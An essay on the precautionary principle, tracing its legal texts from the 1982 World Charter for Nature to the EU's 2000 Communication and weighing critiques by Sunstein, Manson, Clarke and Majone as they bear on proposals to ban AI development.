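# The Precautionary Principle and the Case for Banning AI Development

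## What the precautionary principle says and how it came to be applied to future technologies

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for public decisions about dangers that science has not yet confirmed. The rules share the idea that lack of scientific certainty about a harm is no reason to withhold protection against it. Environmental lawyers and officials developed the principle for pollution in the 1970s and 1980s, and it now appears in dozens of treaties and in European Union law. Since about 2000, people have also applied it to technologies whose dangers nobody has yet observed, including artificial intelligence, and some have used it to argue for halting research altogether.

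The main argument for the precautionary principle comes from cases where waiting for proof of harm went badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late for many of the people who had breathed it. The popular summary of the principle, "better safe than sorry", is useless as a rule until someone specifies how bad the danger must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what a government should then do.

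In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Neil Manson found a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy in every version of the principle. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises and builds on his analysis. The harm condition, which Manson calls the "damage condition", specifies the kind of harm that counts. The knowledge condition specifies how well supported the link between the activity and the harm must be. The remedy is the required response, which can range from more research to a complete stop. Changing any one of the three gives a different principle. A weak version permits precautions without full certainty, usually only against serious harm and at reasonable cost. A strong version requires restriction whenever harm is possible, and makes the proponent of the activity prove it safe.

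### The texts, from 1982 to 2000

The German *Vorsorgeprinzip* is the principle of *Vorsorge*, or making provision in advance. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) traces the idea to the first international environmental initiatives of the 1970s, and its maturity as a legal principle to German environmental policy in the 1980s.

According to the European Commission, the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) was the first international recognition of the precautionary principle. It passed by 111 votes to one, with 18 abstentions and the United States opposed. Paragraph 11(b) applies to activities that carry a "significant risk to nature". Their proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and where people do not fully understand the possible adverse effects, the activities ["should not proceed"]. This is about as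 strict as the principle has ever been. People rarely understand all the effects of a new activity, so a government that followed the paragraph to the letter would stop a great many of them. Governments were not bound to follow it, because the Charter is a resolution rather than a treaty.

In 1987, ministers of the North Sea states took a more careful position, agreeing that precaution "may require action" against the most dangerous substances before there was clear proof of a causal link. The word "may" left each of them free to decide whether to act.

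The wording that lawyers now treat as standard comes from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at the 1992 UN conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro. Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", the principle forbids using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. It rules out only that reason. As Turner and Hartzell point out, someone who takes no precautions still complies as long as he does not give scientific uncertainty as his reason, and he could cite the expense instead.

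Six years later, dissatisfaction with how governments practised risk assessment led to a much more demanding text. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group, brought 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists to Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of a potentially harmful activity. It also calls for a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors", which on paper extended the principle well beyond pollution.

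| | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Wingspread Statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment |
| Knowledge condition | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causal links not fully established |
| Remedy | No delaying of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty | Precautionary measures, with no limit on cost |
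| Burden of proof | No rule | On the proponent of the activity |

Rio and Wingspread hardly differ over evidence, but Wingspread is stronger because it covers lesser harms, calls for action where Rio only forbids using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, does not limit measures to cost-effective ones, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It still does not require a ban. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four things that "precautionary measures" could mean: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and arranging in advance to repair it. Wingspread leaves open which of these to choose and who should pay.

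The last of the founding documents is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The European Community's treaty explicitly mentioned the principle only in its title on the environment, and did not define it. The Commission extended it to human, animal and plant health and tried to explain how officials should use it. They must first identify a potentially harmful effect and evaluate it scientifically as completely as they can. The principle applies only if that evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" but cannot determine how large the risk is. A minority view among scientists can be enough if it is credible.

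The Commission was also wary of excessive measures. It said that measures must be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with those taken in similar cases, based on an examination of costs and benefits, and open to review as the science develops. They must not aim at zero risk. The Commission said a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and "the sole possible response" in others, but it gave no test for telling the two apart. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone soon attacked the document on other grounds, but the lack of a test matters most to anyone who wants to use the principle to defend a ban.

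Applegate (2002), in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, compares treaties and declarations element by element and finds that the principle weakened over time, "from a tiger to a housecat". The required harm rose from "possibly damaging effects" to serious or irreversible damage, a scientific evaluation became a precondition, and cost became a factor in the remedy. Wingspread runs against the trend, but private individuals wrote it and did not need any government's signature. Applegate also insists that critics caricature the principle when they describe it as a command to ban, since no text is that absolute. That holds for Rio and the Commission, but less clearly for paragraph 11(b) of the Charter, where "should not proceed" means at least a halt until someone understands the effects.

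### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a company wants to sell a new chemical, and nobody can tell whether it causes cancer even after every affordable test. On the same evidence, the company may sell the chemical if the public has to prove harm, but not if the company has to prove safety.

Many countries already place the burden of proof on producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale. The European Commission describes this as one way of applying the precautionary principle, in which the law treats such substances as hazardous until the business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission refused to make this a general rule and preferred to decide case by case.

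Applegate uses the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's ranking of versions of the principle by how they treat uncertainty. The mildest version, found in the Rio Declaration, says that uncertainty does not justify inaction. A middle version says that uncertainty justifies action. The strictest requires restricting an activity until whoever creates the risk has proved it safe. Applegate holds that no actual version expressly goes that far. The Wingspread Statement comes very close, though its drafters did not say how much proof would be enough or what should happen in the meantime.

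The standard of proof a proponent must meet matters a good deal, because showing that a product is probably safe is an ordinary research task, while excluding every conceivable harm is impossible. There will be at least some data on a product already in use, but there may be almost no evidence on either side about a technology that nobody has built, so deciding who bears the burden of proof nearly decides the case.

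### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Lack of scientific certainty" covers several conditions that decision theorists distinguish. They speak of risk when one can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, as with a bet on a roulette wheel.

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is the situation in which one can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum 2005) notes that Knight and John Maynard Keynes each distinguished it from calculable risk in 1921. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying for reasons nobody quite understands. Some scientists believe that adding iron acetate will save it, others that it will recover without help, and others that it will die regardless. Nobody can say how likely each outcome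 is. The iron acetate would do some harm to the land animals that drink there, and the lake might die anyway, but it might also die for lack of a treatment that would have saved it. Writers on precaution disagree about whether treating the lake or leaving it alone is the cautious choice.

Ignorance means that the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, no one had considered whether these chemicals might damage the ozone layer.

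These boundaries are disputed. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory in which a probability need only express an agent's own degree of belief, so an agent can always assign one. Dupuy and Grinbaum observe that this removes Knight's distinction, and with it the difference between precaution and ordinary prevention. They also object that the principle presupposes that decision-makers know they are uncertain. People who are fully ignorant may not know that they are missing anything, and so cannot tell whether the principle applies to them.

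### From pollution to machines that nobody had built

The early texts dealt with substances that were already in the water or the air. The ministers of 1987 did not know exactly what a given chemical was doing to the North Sea, but their scientists could sample the chemical. States later applied the principle to genetically modified organisms, which existed but whose harms were conjectural. Under the Cartagena Protocol, the biosafety agreement that states concluded in January 2000, a country may restrict the import of a modified organism even though scientific knowledge of its possible harms is insufficient.

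The German philosopher Hans Jonas had already laid the philosophical ground for going further. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in English in 1984), he argued that people should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss, because modern technology has very large effects that nobody can foresee. Turner and Hartzell count this as an early version of the precautionary principle, but complain that Jonas never said how much more weight prophecies of doom should get.

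In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people. He thought small groups might be able to use these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants. He also thought the technologies' products might be able to copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

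The best-known of these fears concerned self-replicating nanomachines. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler had described devices that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If such devices escaped control and could feed on ordinary matter, they might consume the living world, an outcome people came to call "grey goo". In the three-part scheme, the harm could hardly be worse, the knowledge condition requires little more than an argument that the harm is physically possible, and the remedy covers research as well as products and emissions. None of the official texts had combined the three in this way.

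In 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation that had been involved in disputes over farm biotechnology, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It argued that almost nothing was known about what engineered particles do inside the body. This demand was much closer to the Rio Declaration than Joy's was, because the particles already existed, laboratories could test them for toxicity, and the halt was meant to give governments time to evaluate the technology. Joy and the ETC Group both wanted restrictions on nanotechnology, but an argument for one set of restrictions gives little support to the other.

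Dupuy and Grinbaum agreed that most nanotechnology of their day consisted of materials whose problems were toxicological, and that self-replicating machinery might never arrive. But they still took the possibility of losing control of a technology seriously. They argued that engineers increasingly saw being surprised by their own creations as a sign of success and were deliberately starting processes they would not control, so control could be lost without an accident or malice. They thought the precautionary principle was the wrong tool for such cases, because its users assume that further research will reduce uncertainty, when research on a complex system sometimes leaves the decision-maker less certain than before.

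By 2005, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering were commonly grouped together. *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle* (Clarke, 2005) examines proposals to halt or restrict research in all three because of possible catastrophes, and notes that proponents typically invoked the precautionary principle. Clarke rejected the view that the principle justifies such restrictions. Like Manson and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he argued that versions strong enough to support them contradict themselves and that weaker versions support too little. Some defenders of precaution do not want it to imply a ban. Stirling, who names artificial intelligence among the fields that need precaution, describes it as a way of "steering innovation, not blocking it", through a wider search for evidence and alternatives.

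### What "banning AI development" can mean

Proposals to ban AI development differ in their remedies at least as much as the texts on pollution do, and an argument for one proposal can easily fail for another.

Proposals to ban AI development differ first in what they would stop. Those that Clarke discussed covered artificial intelligence research as a whole, so they would also end work on medical imaging and translation. A narrower ban would apply only to training above a set scale. Developers train a modern AI system by running an enormous number of calculations over data, and a law could cap that number. An inspector can in principle check the figure before a training run begins, which is an advantage. But the amount of computation is only a proxy for what the system will be able to do, and as methods improve, the same cap would allow more capable systems. The narrowest ban would cover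 only superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It would target the feared technology directly and leave other AI untouched, but somebody would have to judge, from less capable systems, which project is about to produce superintelligence.

Restrictions also differ in duration. A prohibition is a legal ban, which may have no end date; a moratorium is a temporary or conditional halt; pacing is a deliberate slowing without a halt. The terms of a conditional halt determine who carries the burden of proof. If the halt ends only when developers have shown that their systems are safe, they carry the burden, and the halt may last for ever. If it lapses after two years unless a regulator finds a reason to renew it, the public carries the burden. The difference between these two moratoria may matter more than the difference between a moratorium and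 a prohibition. The Commission's guidelines of 2000 point towards a condition rather than a calendar date, since they tie how long a precautionary measure lasts to the state of scientific knowledge.

Bans also differ in geographic reach. A single legislature can pass a national ban, but a worldwide ban needs a treaty and a way to check that its parties comply. National bans are still worthwhile for many pollutants, since a country that stops using a pesticide gets cleaner rivers even if distant countries keep using it. But a national ban on superintelligence does not protect the country if another country builds it.

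## The argument that the strong principle forbids everything: Sunstein, Manson and Clarke

A national ban on AI can create a danger of its own by leaving the country exposed to another country's AI. The best-known criticism of the precautionary principle is that every precaution creates dangers. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argued that the strong version therefore gives governments no direction, since it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. He developed the argument more fully a year later in a law-review article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Another familiar complaint is that the strong version would bankrupt any country that tried to guard against every remote danger. Sunstein largely agreed, but he pointed out that poverty is also a danger, so the principle should require precautions against it too.

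Sunstein accepted the weak version. People wear seat belts and buy smoke alarms against accidents that will probably never happen to them, and he saw no reason why governments should behave differently. He called the weak version a truism, but a useful one, because industries tend to demand proof of harm before they accept controls, and some of the public agree. In a poll from the late 1990s, nearly a fifth of Americans thought that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain. Sunstein thought the remaining task was to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, while somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to inform the public, and still stronger evidence might justify a restriction.

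Sunstein criticised the strong version of the principle, which he took to apply even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. To avoid an absurd rule, he added a plausibility threshold, so that one person's unsupported fear does not count. But he set the threshold very low because he thought the principle's enthusiasts did. Once a feared harm meets this threshold, there is something like a presumption in favour of strict controls.

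### How a precaution breaks its own rule

A government that requires years of testing for a new medicine protects patients from a drug that might poison them, but if the drug works, some patients will die waiting for it. Their lives are an opportunity benefit, a good lost when a government restricts an activity. Sunstein asks whether it is more "precautionary" to require long testing or to do the opposite. The strong version of the principle doesn't settle the question, since people may die either way.

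He makes the same point about genetically modified food, which might damage ecosystems or health but might also give poor countries cheaper and more nutritious crops. He does not claim that the crops would do this or that the benefits would outweigh the risks, because under the strong version the possibility is enough.

A precaution can also create or increase a different danger, which Sunstein calls a substitute risk. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which warms the climate. If manufacturers give up asbestos, some of the substitutes they use may cause cancer. After the Chernobyl accident the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout, and Sunstein cites a radiation specialist who complained that nobody had compared the cancers this might prevent with the anxiety, illness and suicides it might cause. Sunstein also gives the example of ground-level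 ozone, which harms people's health. There is some evidence that it also reduces cataracts and skin cancer, so a regulator who must act on unproven causal links would have to both limit it strictly and leave it alone.

The last route is through money, and it applies to the most policies. Richer people tend to be healthier, so a regulation that raises prices or puts people out of work may shorten some lives. Economists have tried to estimate how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death, and Sunstein reports estimates of $7 million, $15 million and $50 million. He also reports a study in which a loss of income among the poorest fifth of the population had twice the effect on deaths of a loss among the richest fifth. If any of this is right, every expensive regulation is a possible threat to life, whatever its subject.

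### The arsenic standard

Sunstein's most usable numbers come from a 2001 dispute over arsenic in American drinking water. The limit stood at 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration had sought to cut it to 10. The stricter standard would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year or more than 100. Sunstein observed that spending $200 million might itself cause as many as 30 deaths. The calculations below divide $200 million by each of the three estimates, using 100 as the upper figure for lives saved.

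| Regulatory cost per life lost | Lives the spending costs each year | Result if the standard saves 6 | Result if the standard saves 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | about 29 | 23 more deaths | 71 fewer deaths |
| $15 million | about 13 | 7 more deaths | 87 fewer deaths |
| $50 million | 4 | 2 fewer deaths | 96 fewer deaths |

The stricter standard prevents more deaths than it causes in four of the six combinations, sometimes by a wide margin. A regulator could try to judge how likely each combination is and choose accordingly. Someone who follows the strong version cannot use the table this way, because they ask only whether a policy might do harm. The stricter standard might cause 23 more deaths a year than it prevents, and keeping the old one might lead to 96 more deaths than replacing it, so the strong version forbids both.

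Removing arsenic also carried a substitute risk. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost had forced water companies in parts of the West and Midwest to close. Their customers then dug private wells, whose water was worse than what the companies had supplied.

The link between regulatory spending and deaths is the weakest part of the calculation. Economists dispute it, and Sunstein declined to endorse any of the figures. This hardly affects his argument, because someone who dismisses the link as unproven is demanding more proof than he does for the harm from low doses of arsenic, and the strong version does not allow him to demand it. The example is therefore good evidence that nobody can apply the strong version consistently. Sunstein did not offer it as evidence against the arsenic standard, and it would be poor evidence for that purpose.

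In a later essay, *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) called the strong version "incoherent" because it bans the same steps it requires.

### Why it still seems to give advice

Many people believe the strong version has told them what to do, which is strange if it forbids everything. Sunstein explained this by arguing that they look at only some of the risks. He thought they had no choice, because no society can be very cautious about everything at once. Europe, for example, has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease. He thought it futile to ask which is more cautious in general. Instead, he drew on five findings from psychology to explain why people notice the risks that they do.

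One is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. In experiments, people who owned a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it much more than people who did not. People see the harm a new technology does as a loss and the cures it might have brought as missed gains, so they give the cures less weight. They also worry more about new dangers than about old ones of the same size, such as road accidents, which kill tens of thousands of Americans each year without causing much alarm.

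This often goes with a belief that nature is kind and that danger comes from human meddling. Most people think that natural chemicals are safer than manufactured ones, but 85 per cent of toxicologists in one survey disagreed. One researcher attributed 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England to radiation, but only 25 of them to man-made sources.

People who rely on the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Americans buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and gradually stop as the memory fades. France depends heavily on nuclear power, and Sunstein thought no strong movement against it had arisen there partly because the country had had no serious accident. Nobody can remember a catastrophe caused by AI, but one study he cites suggests that a vivid film can raise people's sense of a danger much as a recent disaster does.

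People sometimes hardly consider likelihood at all, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. His best evidence is an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid an unpleasant outcome. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. When the outcome was a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so people would pay only $3 more to avoid a chance 99 times greater. Similarly, in an experiment of Sunstein's own, a tenfold change in the risk of death from arsenic made less difference to what people would pay when he described the deaths in gripping terms than when he described them drily.

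He thought the fifth tendency, system neglect, was in a way the most important. People treat a problem in isolation and overlook the other effects of their remedy. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated region, and a computer calculated the effects of their decisions over the following decades. Many of them, including highly educated professionals, caused disasters. They added cattle, which led to overgrazing, or drilled wells without considering the energy that the drilling would need. In New York, parents demanded that schools remove asbestos, although the risk to a child was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. They changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks.

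These findings describe how people judge risks, so they cannot show that any particular fear is wrong. Sunstein thought the facts justified strong controls on greenhouse gases, even though probability neglect had helped make those controls popular. People are also too optimistic about their own safety, and officials may ignore a harm that will arrive only after they have left office. One could therefore defend the strong version as a corrective to complacency without claiming that it is logically sound. Sunstein accepted that it sometimes has this good effect. But he noted that both sides of a dispute often involve health and the environment, as with nuclear power, and that the people who would gain from a new technology may be even easier to overlook. The poor farmers and consumers who might benefit from genetically modified crops, for example, have little influence over European food policy.

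Steve Clarke, the philosopher who applied these criticisms to AI, adds a simpler explanation of why people miss the contradiction. In a chapter of Sollie and Düwell's *Evaluating New Technologies* (2009), he points out that people apply the principle to one proposal at a time. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, requires an analyst to compare options by adding up the gains and losses of each and adjusting them for probability. Someone using the strong version examines a technology, finds that it might do harm and concludes that it must stop. He would notice the contradiction only if he then examined stopping in the same way, which the method doesn't require. On this account, even a level-headed official could miss it.

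### Manson and the catastrophe on the other side

Neil Manson reached a similar paradox through theology, in an argument that Clarke retells in Sollie and Düwell's volume. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal had reasoned that people should believe in God even if they think his existence very unlikely, because belief requires little of them and the possible reward is enormous. The standard reply is that there are many possible gods. Thor might exist, for example, and might admit to heaven only those who believe in him and in no other god. By Pascal's reasoning, people should therefore also believe in Thor, which means not believing in God. The reasoning leads to contradictory conclusions because any possibility, however faint, can decide the matter if the stakes are high enough.

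Manson thought a strong precautionary principle has the same fault. Climate change might be disastrous, so the principle requires the United States to cut its carbon emissions to the level set by the Kyoto Protocol. But those cuts would change how Americans live. They might set off a worldwide depression and then general disorder, and a dictatorship might replace American democracy. This would also be a disaster, so the principle also requires the United States not to make the cuts.

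Most of Sunstein's examples have at least some evidence on both sides. Coal-fired power stations emit carbon dioxide, for instance, and drug trials take time. Manson's argument requires only that someone can imagine the second disaster, without any evidence for it. It therefore applies more widely than Sunstein's, because a person with enough imagination can always think of a way that banning a technology could turn out worse than allowing it. The lack of evidence also makes Manson's argument easier to answer, since a rule that required even modest evidence would exclude many such scenarios.

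### Clarke's dilemma for future technologies

Advocates of halting research on AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering needed a principle that applied to harms nobody had seen. *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle* argues that the strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves and the consistent ones are too weak to justify a halt.

In his 2009 chapter, Clarke classes the Rio Declaration as a weak version of the principle. He thinks it is fully compatible with cost-benefit analysis and adds only a warning against ignoring risks that scientists have not established with certainty. His example of the strong version is a declaration from a 1994 European conference on the protection of the seas. It says that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient reason to stop it.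 Neither the activity's benefits nor the dangers of the alternatives matter.

In his view, whether the Wingspread Statement is a weak or a strong principle depends on what the proponent has to prove. It is weak if the proponent has to show only that the likely benefits exceed the likely costs, and strong if the proponent has to show that there is no risk of serious harm.

Applied to AI, the argument is that the strong principle forbids both building a machine more capable than people and refraining from building it. The machine might escape human control and end humanity. But a pandemic or an asteroid might also end humanity, and refraining could be fatal if the machine would have found the vaccine or a way to deflect the asteroid in time.

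Sunstein's other arguments also imply that the strong principle forbids a ban on AI. If AI would speed up the discovery of medicines, a ban would lead to the deaths of people those medicines would have saved. If a ban cost the world economy $150 billion a year, and every $15 million lost led to one death, it would also cause 10,000 deaths a year. These harms are serious, but much smaller than the end of humanity. A defender of precaution could exclude them by narrowing the harm condition to extinction and disasters close to it. The pandemic and the asteroid would still count against a ban, because in those cases the harm from not building AI is as large as the harm from building it.

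Rupert Read similarly argues, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, that precaution escapes the usual criticisms if people reserve it for threats whose downside could be indefinitely bad. This seems a good answer for climate change, unless one shares Manson's fears about what emission cuts might lead to. It helps less with AI, because some advocates of AI value it as a protection against other catastrophes.

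The argument against the weak principle is less secure than Clarke makes it look. A weak principle cannot justify a ban by itself, since it leaves the costs and benefits to be weighed, but the weighing may favour a ban. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of eight lives, and hardly anyone would stop a promising technology for that. At one in a thousand, the expected loss is eight million lives, which would justify a great many restrictions. Whether a ban is justified then depends mostly on the estimate of the probability. The precautionary principle contributes only the rule that the estimate need not rest on proof, which matters when opponents of a ban say that nobody has proved the danger.

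### Replies to the argument

Some people have held the strong version of the principle, although defenders of precaution often say that Sunstein attacks a principle nobody holds. The defenders have some support, since Applegate found that no official text is an absolute command to ban, and Sunstein himself called the European Commission's guidelines "quite sensible". But the conference on the seas is one example of the strong version. Sunstein quotes another from 2002, when the president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth told a US Senate committee, in testimony about cloning and genetic modification, that the principle requires governments to prevent an activity that might do significant damage "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Sunstein's argument therefore refutes some campaigners but does not apply to most of the law. If Clarke is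 right that only a strong version could justify halting a technology before anybody has built it, then the campaigners' version is the one that matters for AI.

Per Sandin and four co-authors defended the principle in a 2002 paper, *Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle*. Clarke counts it among the early attempts to deal with the paradox, but argued in 2005 that it did not succeed. Sandin later appealed to common sense, an argument Clarke answers at length in Sollie and Düwell's collection. In Sandin's example, a hiker at a mountain stream wonders whether a dead reindeer is lying in the water upstream, so he either does not drink or boils the water first. He seems to be following something like the strong version of the principle, yet he is not paralysed, so perhaps the paradox has a solution that philosophers have yet to find.

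Clarke replies that the hiker is probably weighing more than he realises. Some psychologists think people make decisions partly by conscious reasoning and partly by unconscious processes. If the hiker were dangerously dehydrated, he would feel a powerful thirst, which might overrule his caution. In that case he was weighing the risks of drinking against the benefits all along. Clarke admits that the science is not advanced enough to settle this. A plainer weakness of the example is that boiling the water takes the hiker almost no effort. Sunstein endorsed such easy precautions under the name of "prudent avoidance". The hard cases are those where the precaution is expensive or dangerous.

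Another defence uses cost-benefit analysis when probabilities are known and the precautionary principle under Knightian uncertainty, when they are not. Clarke doubts that the two kinds of case can be kept separate. Generals going to war face many unknowns, but they still have some rational basis for judging one strategy more likely to succeed than another. Most real decisions mix risk and uncertainty in this way, so people would still have to choose between the two methods.

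Sunstein considered a related defence, that the strong version is the maximin rule, under which one picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This would at least allow a choice. He answered that people who mean maximin should argue for it by name. He also worried that it would direct money towards the dangers scientists understand least, since those have the most frightening worst cases, and he thought further research would often be a better response than assuming the worst.

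The philosophers John Weckert and James Moor offered a moral solution in 2006. They accepted that forbidding an action can cause harm by preventing some good it would have done. But most moral philosophers think the duty not to harm people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. For example, it is wrong to let a child drown when one could easily save her, but it is worse to cause her to drown. Weckert and Moor placed a third duty between these two duties: the duty to avert harms that one's own past conduct may cause, as when somebody has taken down the sign that warned the child of deep water. Under this ranking, a technology's harms count for more than the benefits people lose without it, so the principle can give a definite answer.

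This is the most direct challenge to Sunstein, because it defends the asymmetry that he attributed to psychological error. People who worry more about the harm a technology does than about what they lose without it may be applying an ordinary moral distinction rather than suffering from loss aversion.

Clarke objects first that in some cases the duties on each side are of the same kind. American emissions contribute to climate change, so the US government has a duty to prevent the damage. But the government also bears some responsibility for the social conditions that might turn economic hardship into unrest, so it has a similar duty not to provoke that unrest. He also objects that the stronger kind of duty does not always take precedence. Suppose a well-meaning bystander is about to set off a bomb by accident, and the only way to stop him is to knock him out with a rock. Most people would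 throw the rock, even though it harms an innocent man and the duty on the other side is only a duty to rescue.

Weckert and Moor's ranking supports a ban on AI less clearly than it first seems to. A company whose machine destroys humanity has broken the duty not to harm, while a government that forbids the machine and later cannot stop a pandemic has only failed to help. But the bomb example shows how much the number of lives can matter, and here everyone's life is at stake on both sides. A government that enforces a ban is also acting, and it is responsible for the harm that enforcement causes.

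That leaves the plausibility threshold. Sunstein had already included a minimal one, and his examples easily meet it. A higher threshold would be a better answer to Manson. If nobody has any evidence that emission cuts lead to dictatorship, then under a rule that requires evidence, the United States can disregard the dictatorship and must cut its emissions. But it is hard to decide where to set the threshold. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who wanted to restrict precaution to realistic outcomes, conceded that he had no satisfactory way of separating them from unrealistic ones, and Clarke thinks that others who tried did no better.

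With AI, much depends on which fears meet the threshold for evidence. Suppose there is decent evidence that developers could lose control of a superintelligent system, but none that a disaster is coming that only such a system could avert. The strong version then forbids building the system but not banning it, at least as far as extinction is concerned. If the evidence for losing control is no better than the evidence for grey goo was, neither fear may meet the threshold, and the principle gives no guidance. If both meet it, the principle again forbids both building the system and banning it, because a threshold determines which dangers count but not how much weight each should have. A defender could make the rule consistent by also asking which disaster is more likely and which policy would do more to prevent it, but that would mean giving up the strong version for the weighing of risks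 that Sunstein recommended.

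## The objection from decision theory and from politics: Majone and the formal critics

Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives governments no direction. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone thought it would lead them to definite but often bad decisions. In *What Price Safety?*, Majone (2002) criticised the European Commission's 2000 guidelines because he thought the principle conflicted with the theory of rational choice and that governments could use it to protect their own industries. He did not reject the principle entirely, and the exception he made may cover human extinction.

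### Why consistent caution ends at zero

Majone began with how regulators set limits on toxic chemicals. They usually have results from animals given high doses, and must estimate from these what much lower doses do to people. They choose a curve that gives the lifetime probability of harm at each dose, but many different curves fit the same results. On some curves, the chemical is harmless below a certain dose, which is a natural place to set the limit. On others, such as a straight line, every dose carries some risk, and no limit above zero is obviously right.

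Defenders of precaution often say that if science cannot settle which dose-response curve is correct, a regulator should use the safest. Majone replied that it is not clear where to stop. Even among the curves on which every dose is harmful, some would justify stricter limits than others. The regulator could also insist on experiments with the most sensitive species, then the most sensitive strain of that species, and finally the most sensitive animal. A regulator who was cautious at every step would end up allowing no exposure at all, and would need a reason other than caution to stop earlier. Majone called this the principle's main conceptual problem.

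Anyone who argues for a ban on AI from caution alone has a similar problem. Banning superintelligence is cautious, capping the computation that developers may use is more cautious, and ending all AI research is more cautious still. An advocate who wants to ban only superintelligence has to argue that the further restrictions would sacrifice too many benefits for the safety they add. The Commission's rule against aiming at zero risk allows this answer, but the answer requires weighing the benefits of each restriction against its drawbacks.

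### Expected loss and minimax

Majone's own method of weighing comes from decision theory. A decision-maker can take one of several actions, A₁, A₂ and so on, and does not know which of several events, E₁ to Eₙ, will happen. Each event has a probability *p*, and each combination of an action and an event leads to a loss *l*. The expected loss of an action is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability:

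expected loss of Aᵢ = p₁lᵢ₁ + p₂lᵢ₂ + … + pₙlᵢₙ

The decision-maker should choose the action with the smallest sum of losses, each weighted by its probability. Majone cites a textbook proof that any other rule can lead to inconsistent decisions, especially if it leaves out the losses or the probabilities.

Minimax, the maximin rule with outcomes written as losses, leaves out probabilities and selects the action whose largest loss is smallest. Majone thought the precautionary principle was quite similar, and he gave two examples of how such a rule goes wrong. In both, the losses could be extra deaths from a toxic substance, in thousands, and *p* is the probability of the bad event.

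| | Loss if the bad event happens | Loss if it does not | Largest loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example: take the risk | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10*p* |
| First example: accept the sure loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second example: take the risk | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1*p* |
| Second example: accept the sure loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first example, minimax always favours the sure loss, because 1 is less than 10. The expected-loss rule favours it only if 10*p* is greater than 1, so the probability of the bad event must be above 1 in 10. If that probability is 1 in 100, the risk has an expected loss of 0.1, a tenth of the sure loss.

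In the second example, minimax still favours the sure loss, because 1 is less than 1.1, but the expected-loss rule favours it only if *p* is above 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. (Majone gave a rougher figure of 0.8.) Suppose again that the bad event has a probability of 1 in 100. Someone using minimax would accept 1,000 certain deaths to avoid a 1 per cent chance of 1,100, although the expected number of deaths from taking the risk is only 11.

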